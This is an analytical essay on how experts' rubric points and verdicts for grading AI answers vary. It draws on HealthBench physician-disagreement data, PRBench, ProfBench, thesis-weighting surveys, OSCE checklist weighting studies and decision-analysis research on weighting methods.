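*PRBench* has two rounds of expert review. While a rubric is being prepared, a second expert reviews and edits it and sends comments to the first expert. After data collection ends, an expert who did not write the task marks "agree" or "disagree" on whether each criterion is well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task, and gives a short written reason. The 93.9% agreement figure is the share of "agree" marks, so it measures acceptance of the criteria, not of their points.

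In ProfBench, reviewers recommend keeping or improving each criterion, and Wang and colleagues report that 41.4% of the criteria were marked as needing improvement at some stage. This figure combines all the reasons a reviewer might have, including unclear wording, overlap or a disputed importance level, so it does not show how often reviewers disagreed with the importance levels. In the one exchange that Wang and colleagues reproduce, from a physics task, the reviewer complains that several criteria depend on definitions given in earlier ones. Wang and colleagues withhold part of the list of requirements because it contains their data vendor's confidential information, so it is unclear whether reviewers had to check the importance levels at all.

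ProfBench's reviewers were commenting on drafts, where the purpose is to ask for changes, while PRBench's 93.9% comes from finished rubrics that another expert had already edited. The two percentages therefore don't show that ProfBench's experts disagree more than PRBench's.

Wang and colleagues also test their scoring scheme by comparing, for three models, the weighted score from the judge's verdicts with the weighted score from human verdicts. The gaps are 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Both scores use the same weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the test supports the judge's verdicts but can't show whether a critical criterion should be worth 4 points or 10. Their experts must write a justification for each criterion, which partly answers the complaint that HealthBench's points have no stated reason. But a justification for including a criterion doesn't necessarily explain why it is major rather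 than minor.

In ResearchRubrics, three people work on each rubric in turn. The first drafts it, the second comments until both are satisfied, and the third does what Sharma and colleagues call a final, independent review and makes the last adjustments. The third person took no part in the earlier steps but starts from the existing rubric. Sharma and colleagues warn that people who only check rubrics written by a language model may anchor, or stay close to what they see first. The same tendency would affect a reviewer who sees a colleague's +4. Their "experts" have strong science or engineering backgrounds and skill in designing tasks, but are not specialists in each question's subject, so even if their disagreement were measured, we could learn little from it about disagreement among physicians or lawyers.

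Wang and colleagues describe repeated rounds of annotation, inspection and revision for LifeSearch. They then checked tasks with low scores for flaws and tightened tasks that proved too easy, so some revisions responded to model performance rather than to disagreement between experts. They also asked people to rank complete reports from seven systems on 30 tasks, and these rankings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the benchmark's. This supports the scores as a whole but is little evidence for the weights, because equal weights might have produced the same ranking.

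PRBench and ProfBench also had experts grade the same answers more than once, which measures agreement on verdicts. Poeltl and colleagues test their judge one criterion at a time, which also concerns verdicts. None of the four datasets whose experts weight criteria separately for each task reports having a second expert set the points without seeing the first expert's, so their published figures can't show how far two of their experts would differ on points.

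Such a check would have added little work to the final review in *PRBench*, because the reviewers were already reading every criterion and writing a reason for each mark. If the original points had been hidden, they could also have chosen their own level and number.

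## Repeat grading and disagreement over whether a criterion is met

Repeat verdicts on whether an answer meets a criterion are easier to find than repeat assignments of points. The most closely studied set comes from HealthBench. To compare its AI judge with physicians, OpenAI had physicians grade answers too, usually two for each answer and criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, used these verdicts to look for the sources of disagreement. The data contain 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer in one conversation. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

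The verdicts cover only the 34 criteria of the Consensus subset, which physicians had already agreed on. So even when physicians agree that a behaviour belongs in a rubric, they often disagree about whether an answer shows it. They could disagree more or less often on the other criteria. A physician usually wrote each of those for a single conversation, which may make them more specific and easier to check.

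### Where the variation in verdicts comes from

About 77% of the verdicts are "met" and the rest are "not met". Verdicts could vary because some physicians are more lenient than others, because some criteria are easier to satisfy, or because of something about the particular case. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the total variance among these sources:

| Source | Share of variance | What it captures |
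|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians mark "met" more often than others overall |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Answers satisfy some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else, including the particular answer |

General leniency therefore explains very little. Seven physicians were outliers, but removing their verdicts lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

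A physician can be average in strictness overall but strict about some criteria and lenient about others. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this pattern, the criterion's share fell by half and the residual stayed the same. This suggests that physicians differ more in how strictly they read particular criteria than in how strict they are overall.

The residual includes more than disagreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as a mixture of two kinds of noise, using terms from the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. Pattern noise is a physician's individual reaction to a particular case, and occasion noise is the difference between what the same physician would decide today and next week. But Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the answer itself, so differences between answers also go into the residual. If one answer clearly tells the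 user to call an ambulance and another clearly doesn't, that difference goes into the residual even if every physician agrees on both verdicts.

The split rate gives a rough idea of how much of the residual is real disagreement. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, two verdicts on a case have a variance of 0.5 when they differ and 0 when they match. Two physicians grading the same case differ about 22% of the time, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. At least 20 of the residual's 81.8 percentage points therefore probably reflect differences between answers that physicians see in the same way. Disagreement is still the largest part of the variation, but its share is smaller than 81.8%.

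Borgohain and Mariathas had little success in predicting which cases physicians would disagree on. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so rewriting a few bad criteria wouldn't solve much. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. A model based on features such as length and wording ranked a case with disagreement above one with agreement 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

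*ClinConsensus* compared verdicts on 82,500 decisions from two groups of physicians, one mostly residents and the other mostly more senior attending physicians. The cases that were hard to grade often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency or what follow-up the patient needs. Graders differ on whether to give credit for a point that the answer only implies.

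### Missing information and medical ambiguity

In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or unclear phrasing, which a follow-up question might resolve. Irreducible uncertainty means that the medicine itself is ambiguous. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these tags to 8,526 cases:

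| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the number of splits divided by the number of agreements. They are 28.0/72.0, or 0.39, when information is missing and 13.2/86.8, or 0.15, when there is no uncertainty. The odds are therefore about 2.55 times as high when information is missing. For genuine medical ambiguity, the ratio is almost exactly 1, which means almost no difference, but the 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

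Missing information would understandably divide graders. The man with chest tightness doesn't say how old he is or whether he has the pain now. If a criterion asks for advice suited to his situation, each physician has to imagine that situation before deciding whether the advice fits. Medical ambiguity needn't divide graders in the same way, because two physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree that an answer called the evidence mixed.

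Fixing this would have limited practical benefit, because the tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. But the tags apply to whole conversations, while the missing detail may matter for one criterion and not for another.

The data have two other limits. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, so a typical disagreement is a tie, with no majority to show which verdict is unusual. No physician graded the same case twice, so we can't tell whether two physicians who disagree hold different views or whether either might have changed their verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Averaging more verdicts would help if physicians are that inconsistent about AI answers, but if they hold different views, the average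 would be stable without showing that they disagree.

### Kappa, and why other fields report higher agreement

The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading, because graders who mark nearly everything "met" will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two graders, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

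Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two physicians agree on 90% of their verdicts. If each marks half the answers "met", chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. If each marks 90% of them "met", chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.44.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which presents a software framework for grading with rubrics, gives an extreme example from a chemistry exam. On one criterion, an AI judge matched the human graders for 93.1% of 29 student answers, but kappa was 0. Nearly all the students had met the criterion, so a judge that marked everyone "met" would have done equally well.

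In HealthBench, two physicians agree about 78% of the time on whether a criterion is met. If each marked 77% of cases "met" at random, they would agree about 65% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.37.

Agreement is higher in *PRBench*. Two experts graded GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks, and their kappa was 0.589. Three AI judges had average kappas of 0.535 to 0.605 with the same experts, so the best judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

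In ProfBench, Wang and colleagues had two more annotators with the same expertise regrade 1,127 answer-criterion pairs. They report agreement of 0.912 by Fleiss' kappa, a measure for more than two graders.

The most likely reason for this gap is that the graders had different kinds of decisions to make. For many ProfBench criteria, the grader checks whether a report states a particular fact, for example that breaching a fund's liquidity policy could damage its credit rating. Wang and colleagues don't show their AI judge the original task, because each criterion is meant to make sense alone. PRBench criteria are also supposed to be objective, but some are less clear-cut. One criterion in the liquidity rubric calls for a single definition of failure "to be used everywhere", and two experts could easily disagree about whether an answer had kept to its definition.

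HealthBench's Consensus criteria have to fit many different conversations, which leaves more to the grader's judgment. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify these criteria, and the majority vote labeled about 70% normative, meaning that they call for a value judgment. Criteria with more normative wording split graders more often, but wording explained only about 1% of the variation. This is weak evidence against attributing disagreement to the criteria, because most of the 34 criteria are normative, which leaves few others to compare them with. Comparing the three benchmarks can't isolate the effect of the criteria either, because the benchmarks also differ in their professions, answers and graders.

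### What one disputed verdict does to a score

A disputed verdict changes an answer's score by the criterion's points divided by the maximum achievable score. Physician A's rubric for the man with chest tightness has a maximum of 20, so the effects are:

| Disputed criterion | Points | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day | +10 | 0.50 |
| Says the cause is probably muscular | −8 | 0.40 |
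| Lists warning signs for calling an ambulance | +6 | 0.30 |
| Asks about medicines and earlier heart trouble | +4 | 0.20 |

Suppose an answer only tells the man to "see a doctor soon". One grader counts this as same-day advice, so the answer scores 0.50. Another doesn't, so it scores 0. A second answer, which only lists the warning signs, scores 0.30 with either grader. If these two answers formed a training group, training would make the first answer more probable under the first grader's scores and the second answer more probable under the other grader's.

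Disagreements about the same answer can also partly cancel out in its score. If one physician gives credit for the warning signs but not for the question about medicines, and another does the reverse, they disagree on two criteria but their scores differ by only 0.10.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, measured how disagreements over individual criteria combine to affect scores. Two physicians graded the same answers and agreed on 75.6% of verdicts (kappa 0.512), which leaves about three disputed verdicts per case. Across 78 cases, their scores differed by 0.235 on average, even though both applied the same points. Many of these differences would offset each other in a benchmark average, unless one grader was consistently more generous. In training, however, each answer's reward depends on the verdicts that answer receives.

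Disputes would do less damage if graders mostly agreed on the criteria with the most points. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with AI judges. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three research systems on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. AI researchers had given each of its 931 criteria a weight from 1 to 3, which produced 2,793 pairs of verdicts:

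| Weight | Pairs of verdicts | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 |
| 3 (core) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 |

The judges agreed least on the nice-to-have criteria, but they agreed no better on the core criteria than on the supporting ones. For the highest-scoring of the three systems, kappa was lowest on the core criteria, at 0.314, so a high weight does not guarantee a reliable verdict.

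These figures come from two AI judges, and human experts may not show the same pattern. Much of the judges' disagreement came from one being more lenient: in 75% of their 600 disagreements, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not. The HealthBench physicians mostly didn't differ in this way.

### Why verdicts can't show disagreement over points

In HealthBench's repeat grading, physicians marked each criterion as met or not met but did not assign points, so the data don't show whether physicians would agree on how much each criterion should count. Suppose physician B agrees with every verdict physician A gives, but thinks the question about medicines and heart trouble deserves 9 points instead of 4. An analysis of their verdicts would find no disagreement. Yet an answer that asks the question and gives no other useful advice would score 0.20 with physician A's points and 0.36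 with physician B's.

The 2.4% physician share is the figure most likely to mislead here. It means that physicians differ little in how often they mark criteria as met, but it doesn't measure whether they would set the same points, or whether a physician who grades leniently also sets small penalties. The high kappa in ProfBench has the same limitation.

Disagreements over verdicts and over points probably also have different causes. Many verdict disputes depend on the exact words of an answer, such as "soon", but a physician can set points before seeing any answers. Genuine medical ambiguity could matter more for points than for verdicts. For example, two physicians who disagree about a drug can agree that an answer recommends it, but one would reward the recommendation and the other would penalize it. No one has tested this with the HealthBench conversations.

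*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) provides some direct evidence that agreement on one judgment doesn't carry over to another. Physicians judged whether answers from five AI models were correct, and they agreed on 80% to 89% of the answers, with kappas from 0.56 to 0.66. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.598 for correctness but was only 0.208 for the physicians' ratings of how difficult the questions were. Difficulty, like importance, is a matter of degree and can't be checked against the text of an answer, though the two aren't the same.

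*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) comes closer to the question of points, although most of its evidence concerns AI models. Two successive models from one family graded how much each of 171 omissions from clinical notes mattered, and agreed with a kappa of 0.177. Two models from different families, using written definitions of the importance levels, reached 0.662. Written definitions may therefore help a great deal, though the two figures come from different pairs of models. *PRBench* expected a similar benefit from its severity levels.

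In a very small check in the same study, two clinicians applied the same written definitions of the levels but differed from the existing grades in opposite directions. One, from outside the research team, graded 12 omissions, matching the existing grade on nine and choosing a lower level for three. The other, a member of the team, graded 20 and chose a higher level for four.

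## Studies in which many experts weight the same criteria

Measuring disagreement about points directly requires several experts to weight the same list of criteria without seeing each other's numbers. Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Based Thesis Assessment* with 84 university thesis supervisors, mostly in Germany. Related evidence comes from clinical examinations of medical students and from decision analysis, which studies how people choose between options that differ in several respects. None of these studies involved physicians setting points for AI answers, so how far the findings apply to them has to be argued separately.

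### Thesis supervisors and an AI grader

The supervisors weighted 35 criteria used by RubiSCoT, an AI system that grades theses. Gursahaney and colleagues group the criteria into five thesis chapters: introduction, literature review, research design, results and discussion, and conclusion. For each chapter, each supervisor divided 100% among that chapter's criteria.

Because the total is fixed, a supervisor who wants one criterion to count for more has to take weight from another, whereas a physician in HealthBench can give every criterion 10 points. The fixed total also removes apparent disagreement that arises only because some experts give more points overall than others.

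Gursahaney and colleagues compared the supervisors' mean weights with RubiSCoT's default weights, which its developers had set by their own expert judgment. The average difference was 4.30 percentage points per criterion, which is fairly large given that a chapter has seven criteria on average, making a typical weight about 14%. The biggest gap was in the introduction, where the developers gave "academic positioning" 16 points more than the supervisors did. In the literature review, the developers gave analytical synthesis 15.5 points more. The supervisors gave more weight to how a thesis frames its problem and whether its sources are relevant.

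The 4.30 figure is a comparison of one set of weights with the average of 84 sets, so it doesn't show how much the supervisors differed from each other. Suppose three supervisors each give 60% to a different criterion and 20% to each of the other two. Their mean weights are 33% each, although no supervisor thinks the criteria are equally important. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) warn in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and don't describe individuals.

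Gursahaney and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each criterion's weight across supervisors, but they report only the comparison of means. They have released the survey data, so other researchers could calculate the spread. The study is good evidence that a developer's weights can differ from a profession's average, but its published results don't show how much members of the profession differ from one another.

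### Using the supervisors' weights to grade

Gursahaney and colleagues then tested whether the supervisors' weights would bring RubiSCoT's scores closer to human ones. They used 80 German-language theses that one or two supervisors had already graded. For each chapter, they measured the gap between the AI's score and the human score as a percentage of the human score. The table shows these gaps alongside the change in weights. The last column compares the two human supervisors for the 70 theses that had two.

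| Chapter | Average change in weights (percentage points) | AI–human gap, default weights | AI–human gap, supervisors' mean weights | Gap between two supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 6.92 | 9.94% | 9.76% | 2.51% |
| Literature review | 6.72 | 11.96% | 12.36% | 3.78% |
| Research design | 1.70 | 11.50% | 11.50% | 5.23% |
| Results and discussion | 2.58 | 10.91% | 10.67% | 4.84% |
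| Conclusion | 3.59 | 11.61% | 11.52% | 5.85% |
| Overall | 4.30 | 11.18% | 11.16% | 4.44% |

The supervisors' weights made almost no difference. In the literature review, where the weights changed a lot, the AI's scores moved slightly further from the human scores.

Gursahaney and colleagues also tried separate weights for bachelor's and master's theses, for technical and non-technical subjects, and for all four combinations. Using separate weights for all four combinations worked best, reducing the overall gap to 10.85%. This improvement could easily be chance (p = .458), and the 95% interval runs from 0.57 percentage points worse to 1.26 better. Picking the best of four alternatives to the default also slightly exaggerates even this small gain. Some of the four groups of supervisors were small, since only 19 of the 84 supervisors worked in science and technology subjects.

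The 4.44% in the last column measures agreement on chapter scores, not on weights. Two supervisors could weight the criteria very differently and still give the same score to a uniformly good chapter. The people who answered the anonymous survey also may not have been the ones who graded the theses.

Gursahaney and colleagues suggest that the effect is small because the AI and the supervisors differ mainly in how they read the criteria and judge the evidence. Another possible explanation, which they leave for future research, is that a chapter's criteria may all receive similar scores, so that changing the weights has little effect. For example, if a thesis gets 70 out of 100 for academic positioning and 80 for everything else in the introduction, moving 16 percentage points of weight away from academic positioning raises the chapter score by only 1.6 points.

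Weights can affect scores much more when each criterion is marked as either met or not met. If an answer fails one criterion and meets all the others, the same shift in weight raises its score by 16 points out of 100. The thesis result is therefore weak evidence that physicians' points hardly affect HealthBench scores.

### Weighted checklists in clinical examinations

Medical schools have used points set by clinicians for much longer than AI developers have. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students perform a task at each of several stations, such as taking a patient's history. An assessor scores the performance, often with a checklist, and some schools give more marks to more important items.

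Several clinicians often contribute to these marks, but they don't always mean the same thing by a weight. In *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills*, a study of veterinary examinations, staff gave each item 1 to 3 points for importance. In a suturing task, holding the instruments correctly got 1 point, placing knots next to the wound gap got 2 and keeping everything sterile got 3. Staff then added a point for difficult steps. In *Validity evidence for two objective structured clinical examination stations*, clinical experts instead weighted parts of a shoulder examination by how much each contributes to later decisions. Testing rotator cuff strength counted 1.5 times as much as another group of tests, because weakness there might lead to an MRI scan.

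Two clinicians could therefore agree about the medicine and still assign different points, because one is thinking of difficulty and the other of what the finding would change. A physician writing a rubric for an AI answer could be thinking of either, or of the harm an omission would cause.

The veterinary staff first score the items separately and then meet to evaluate them jointly. *Development of a checklist for evaluating psychiatric reports* used a similar process to set its weights. Focus-group participants allocated up to 50 points among the items in a Delphi process, which collects opinions over several rounds with feedback, and the working group discussed the results until it reached a consensus. The separate scores at the start of such a process are direct evidence of how much people disagreed about the points, which the agreed weights don't show.

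There is better evidence on whether weighting changes the results. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, rescored a final-year examination in Leeds without the weights. About 270 students had completed 13 stations, with a median of 13 checklist items per station. The school uses these stations to decide which students must take 12 more.

The pass/fail decision changed for eight students, or 3%. Five passed only with simple scoring, and three passed only with weighted scoring. Homer and colleagues argue that such averages hide the effect on students near the pass mark. If a tenth of the class is borderline, as they assume, the eight students are about 30% of that group. Reliability, which measures how reproducible the scores are, was 0.69 with weights and 0.68 without. Weighted scores also fitted the assessors' overall grades slightly better, explaining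 53% of the variation within a typical station, compared with 51% for simple scores.

Part of this effect may come from partial credit rather than from the importance of each item. For one item, on whether the student explores the strain on a patient's carer, the original scores were 0, 2 and 4 for poor, adequate and excellent work. The simple scores were 0, 0 and 1, so adequate work went from half credit to none. The 3% therefore can't be attributed to the unequal weights alone.

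Sandilands, Gotzmann and colleagues (2014) were more sceptical of weighting. In *Weighting checklist items and station components on a large-scale OSCE*, they applied four weighting schemes of varying complexity to three sittings of a Canadian licensing examination. Reliability and pass rates were similar under all four, and few candidates' results changed. They recommend that experts spend their time on other parts of the test. Homer and colleagues respond by citing a 2008 study of an American licensing examination by Kahraman, Clauser and Margolis, in which scores using experts' weights matched other measures of clinical skill more closely than equally weighted scores did.

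Weights chosen by experts have little effect on a long examination as a whole, but they can decide the result for someone near the pass mark. For AI rubrics, a single station is a better comparison than the whole examination, because its 13 items are close in number to the 11 criteria in a typical HealthBench rubric. Homer and colleagues found that switching between simple scoring and one set of weights changed 192 pass or fail decisions at individual stations, about 5.5% of the total. But estimating the effect of disagreement over points would require scoring the same students with different clinicians' weights.

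### How the method of asking changes the weights

Experts' numbers also depend on how someone asks for them. Decision analysts have several ways to obtain weights:

- In direct rating, a person gives each criterion a number for its importance.
- In point allocation, a person divides a fixed total, usually 100, among the criteria.
- In swing weighting, a person imagines an option that is at its worst on every criterion, chooses the one improvement they would make first and gives it 100. They then rate the other improvements against it.
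- In a method called SMART, a person gives the least important criterion 10 and works upwards from there.

HealthBench uses a version of direct rating, with negative numbers for faults. *Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020) advises against such ratings, arguing that they regularly distort weights, and uses swing weighting instead. *Judging Relative Importance* (Doyle, Green and Bottomley, 1997) concludes that direct rating and point allocation are not equivalent. Even the thesis supervisors might therefore have produced different weights if they had rated each criterion separately.

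A common objection to direct rating is that "importance" has no clear meaning without a range. Pöyhönen's (1998) dissertation, *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives the example of a job seeker who says salary matters most but still wouldn't accept a worse job for a trivial raise. A weight makes sense only for a particular improvement, such as the difference between the lowest and highest salaries on offer, and swing weighting builds that difference into the question.

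Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, compared five methods in an online experiment with 407 people, most of them students. Each participant thought of three possible jobs and chose two to five criteria for judging them, such as salary. They rated the jobs on each criterion and then weighted the criteria by all five methods in random order. The methods were direct rating (without a fixed total), swing weighting, SMART, tradeoff weighting and the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP). In tradeoff weighting, people adjust two imaginary jobs until they like them equally. In AHP, they compare criteria in pairs using phrases such as "strongly more important".

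The table shows how many times larger the biggest weight was than the smallest, for participants with five criteria.

| Method | Average ratio of largest to smallest weight |
|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 3.5 |
| Direct rating | 3.9 |
| Tradeoff weighting | 4.8 |
| SMART | 6.2 |
| AHP, standard scale | 7.1 to 7.4 |

The differences between swing weighting, direct rating and tradeoff weighting were not statistically reliable, but SMART and the AHP produced more unequal weights, even though the same people were weighting the same criteria for the same decision. Two physicians whose points differ by this much might therefore hold the same opinion but have expressed it differently.

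Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen trace the differences to the numbers people like to use. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and in SMART 44% did. In Pöyhönen's examples, someone using swing weighting might start at 100 and step down, giving 100, 90, 80 and 70. Using SMART, the same person might start at 10 and step up, giving 10, 20, 40 and 70. The criteria are in the same order of importance, but the most important one gets 29% of the total weight under swing weighting and 50% under SMART. An answer that meets only that criterion scores lower than one that meets only the next two under swing weighting (29% to 50%), but higher under SMART (50% to 43%).

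Pöyhönen thinks this probably happens because people use the numbers mainly to rank the criteria. If so, a physician who writes 10 and 5 may mean only that the first criterion matters more, not that it matters twice as much. Physician A's rubric for the man with chest tightness gives 10, 6 and 4 points to its positive criteria and −8 to the false reassurance. Points of 10, 4 and 2 would keep the positive criteria in the same order. But answer Y, which meets every positive criterion and also gives the false reassurance, would then earn 8 points instead of 12. That would put it below answer Z, which earns 10 for the advice to see a doctor.

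Labels don't fully solve this, because people seem to respond to the words and ignore the numbers attached to them. Some AHP participants used the standard scale, where "strongly more important" means a ratio of 5, and others used a revised scale, where it means 2.33. They chose the phrase about equally often, 22% of the time on the standard scale and 18% on the revised one. ProfBench's experts might well have chosen the same labels if "critical" had been worth 10 points instead of 4. If so, their agreement on the labels would be weak evidence that they accept the point values.

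However, the choice of method usually didn't change the decision. All five methods put the same job first for 69% of participants, and gave the same order for all three jobs for 56%. This is reassuring when the options differ greatly, but for nearly a third of participants, the best job depended on how they were asked for their weights.

### Splitting one criterion into several

Weights also change when someone divides a criterion into parts. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, presented in varying detail as three to six criteria in total. According to *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), the participants were 256 graduate business students evaluating a future job. They gave an objective significantly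 more weight when it was presented in greater detail. The effect appeared with several methods, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options.

They suggest that spelling out a criterion makes it more noticeable. A later paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, proposes that people start with equal weights and don't adjust them enough. For example, suppose a physician thinks safety and clarity matter equally and has 100 points to divide. If the list has one criterion for each, equal weights give safety the intended 50 points. If it has three criteria for safety and one for clarity, equal weights give safety 75, and a physician who adjusts only halfway back to 50 gives it 62.5.

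Not everyone shows this bias. In an experiment that Pöyhönen describes, an objective with four parts had an average weight of 0.64 when participants weighted the parts, but only about half when they weighted the objective as a whole. One participant was almost perfectly consistent, giving 0.79 and 0.77. Others gave an objective less weight after it was divided. Correcting every expert's points by the same amount would therefore make some experts' points worse.

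### From a shared list to a new rubric for each conversation

A HealthBench physician usually weights criteria for one conversation, and often wrote those criteria. This makes splitting a criterion a bigger problem than it was in the experiments, because an extra criterion adds its own points instead of taking weight from the others. Suppose a rubric has one safety criterion and one clarity criterion, each worth 6 points. If the physician splits safety into two criteria worth 5 points each, safety rises from 50% of the positive points to 62.5%. A reader can't tell from the rubric alone whether the physician intended this.

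The problem of range is smaller when a criterion can only be met or not met. "Academic positioning" can be better or worse by degrees, so two supervisors may imagine different improvements when they weight it. With "The answer mentions fluid resuscitation", a physician knows which improvement to weight. Physicians can still weight the general topic instead, for example by giving 9 points to a minor detail because it concerns the heart. Swing weighting would suit such criteria well. The physician would imagine an answer that meets none of them, choose the failure to fix first, and rate the others against it.

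Longer lists may make the weights less trustworthy. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen asked people for more tradeoff comparisons than they needed, to check whether the answers were consistent. On a scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1 (the worst possible), average inconsistency rose from 0.15 with three criteria to 0.22 with four and 0.29 with five. Typical HealthBench and ProfBench rubrics are much longer, but these figures can't simply be extended to them, because direct rating is much easier than adjusting imaginary jobs. However, direct rating produces no extra comparisons to check, so a physician's inconsistency would go unnoticed.

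Professional experience might help experts assign weights. The larger weighting experiments mostly used students, who had no responsibility for the outcome, and *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* lists only small groups of professionals, such as 12 staff at an electricity company. A physician who has treated many haemophilia patients may have a firm sense of how much worse it is to omit the call for help than to omit a dose. But medical practice doesn't train physicians to express that sense as 10 points for one and 8 for the other.

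Pöyhönen recommends using more than one method and showing people the consequences of their weights while they can still revise them. Physician A could see that the rubric ranks Y above Z and accept that or change the points. When two physicians weight the same rubric, this check would also separate disagreements about which answer is better from differences that arise only from the choice of numbers.

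These studies largely leave out penalties. The thesis supervisors and the people choosing jobs gave only positive weights, so their results do not measure how much experts would disagree about whether to deduct 3 points or 10 for a false reassurance.

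## Checking experts' points against a simulated panel

Most rubrics for AI answers have only one set of points. A cheaper check than collecting a second set is to ask a panel which criteria are essential, then see whether those criteria have the most points. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Snorkel AI, which supplies data for training AI models, tried this on 60 rubrics written by human experts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played all five members of the panel.

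Half of the rubrics come from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, such as reviewing how a county's ambulance crews handled suspected heart attacks. The other half come from Terminal-Bench, where an AI agent works by typing commands, for example to build a small program. The rubrics average about 15 criteria each.

### From votes to a ratio

Aich and colleagues turn the panel's votes into a number with the content validity ratio, which C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975 for deciding which items belong in a test. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, describe the method. Each panel member labels an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If n of the N members say "essential", then

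content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 when everyone says "essential", 0 when exactly half do, and −1 when nobody does. Suppose five physicians vote on physician A's rubric for the man with chest tightness. For the penalty criterion, "essential" means a good answer must avoid the fault.

| Criterion | Points | "Essential" votes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises seeing a doctor the same day | +10 | 5 | 1.0 |
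| Lists warning signs for calling an ambulance | +6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Says the cause is probably muscular | −8 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Asks about medicines and earlier heart trouble | +4 | 1 | −0.6 |

Aich and colleagues treat a criterion as essential if its ratio is above 0, which requires at least three of the five votes. In this example, the same-day advice and the warning signs qualify.

### Three tests of the points

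Aich and colleagues compare the votes with the points in three ways. They ignore the sign of each number, so physician A's points total 28 rather than 20.

- **Rank correlation** measures whether criteria with higher ratios also have more points. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Physician A's rubric has one pair out of order, because the penalty has more points than the warning signs but fewer votes. Its correlation is therefore positive but below 1.
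- **The share of points on essential criteria** is 16/28, or 0.57, for physician A.
- **The score kept** is how much of the total an answer can keep while failing one essential criterion. An answer that leaves out only the warning signs keeps 22/28, or 0.79.

Aich and colleagues illustrate the fault they are looking for with a made-up rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project. The rubric gives 5 points each for the right filename, clear headings and an error figure, but only 1 for recommending the right decision. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15/16, or 0.94. Their corrected version gives the recommendation 5 points, the error figure 3 and the filename 1, so the same mistake lowers the score to 0.44.

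### Results for the original rubrics

On average, the experts gave more points to criteria that received more "essential" votes from the panel, but the relationship was weak. The mean correlation was +0.195 over 48 rubrics, and it was negative in 10 of them. Aich and colleagues couldn't calculate a correlation for the other 12 rubrics, because the panel had given every criterion within each one the same ratio.

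Chance could produce about as many negative correlations as the 10 that the abstract presents as a surprising finding. With only 15 criteria, a few votes either way can change a rank correlation considerably. For two unrelated lists of that length, the correlation's standard deviation is about 0.19 or 0.27, depending on which of the two common formulas is used. If all 48 rubrics had the same true correlation of 0.195, roughly 7 to 11 would still come out negative. The reported test statistics imply an actual standard deviation across rubrics of about 0.30, slightly more than chance alone would give. Some rubrics may therefore have truly negative correlations, but the study can't show which ones.

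The averages for the other two tests are also hard to interpret. Criteria that the panel called essential had 83.5% of the points, but the panel used that label freely. In the 35 rubrics that Aich and colleagues used for a later experiment, the share was 71.7%. It must therefore have been practically 100% in the other 25, so the panel's majority apparently called every criterion in those rubrics essential. In that case, the share doesn't measure how well the expert distributed the points.

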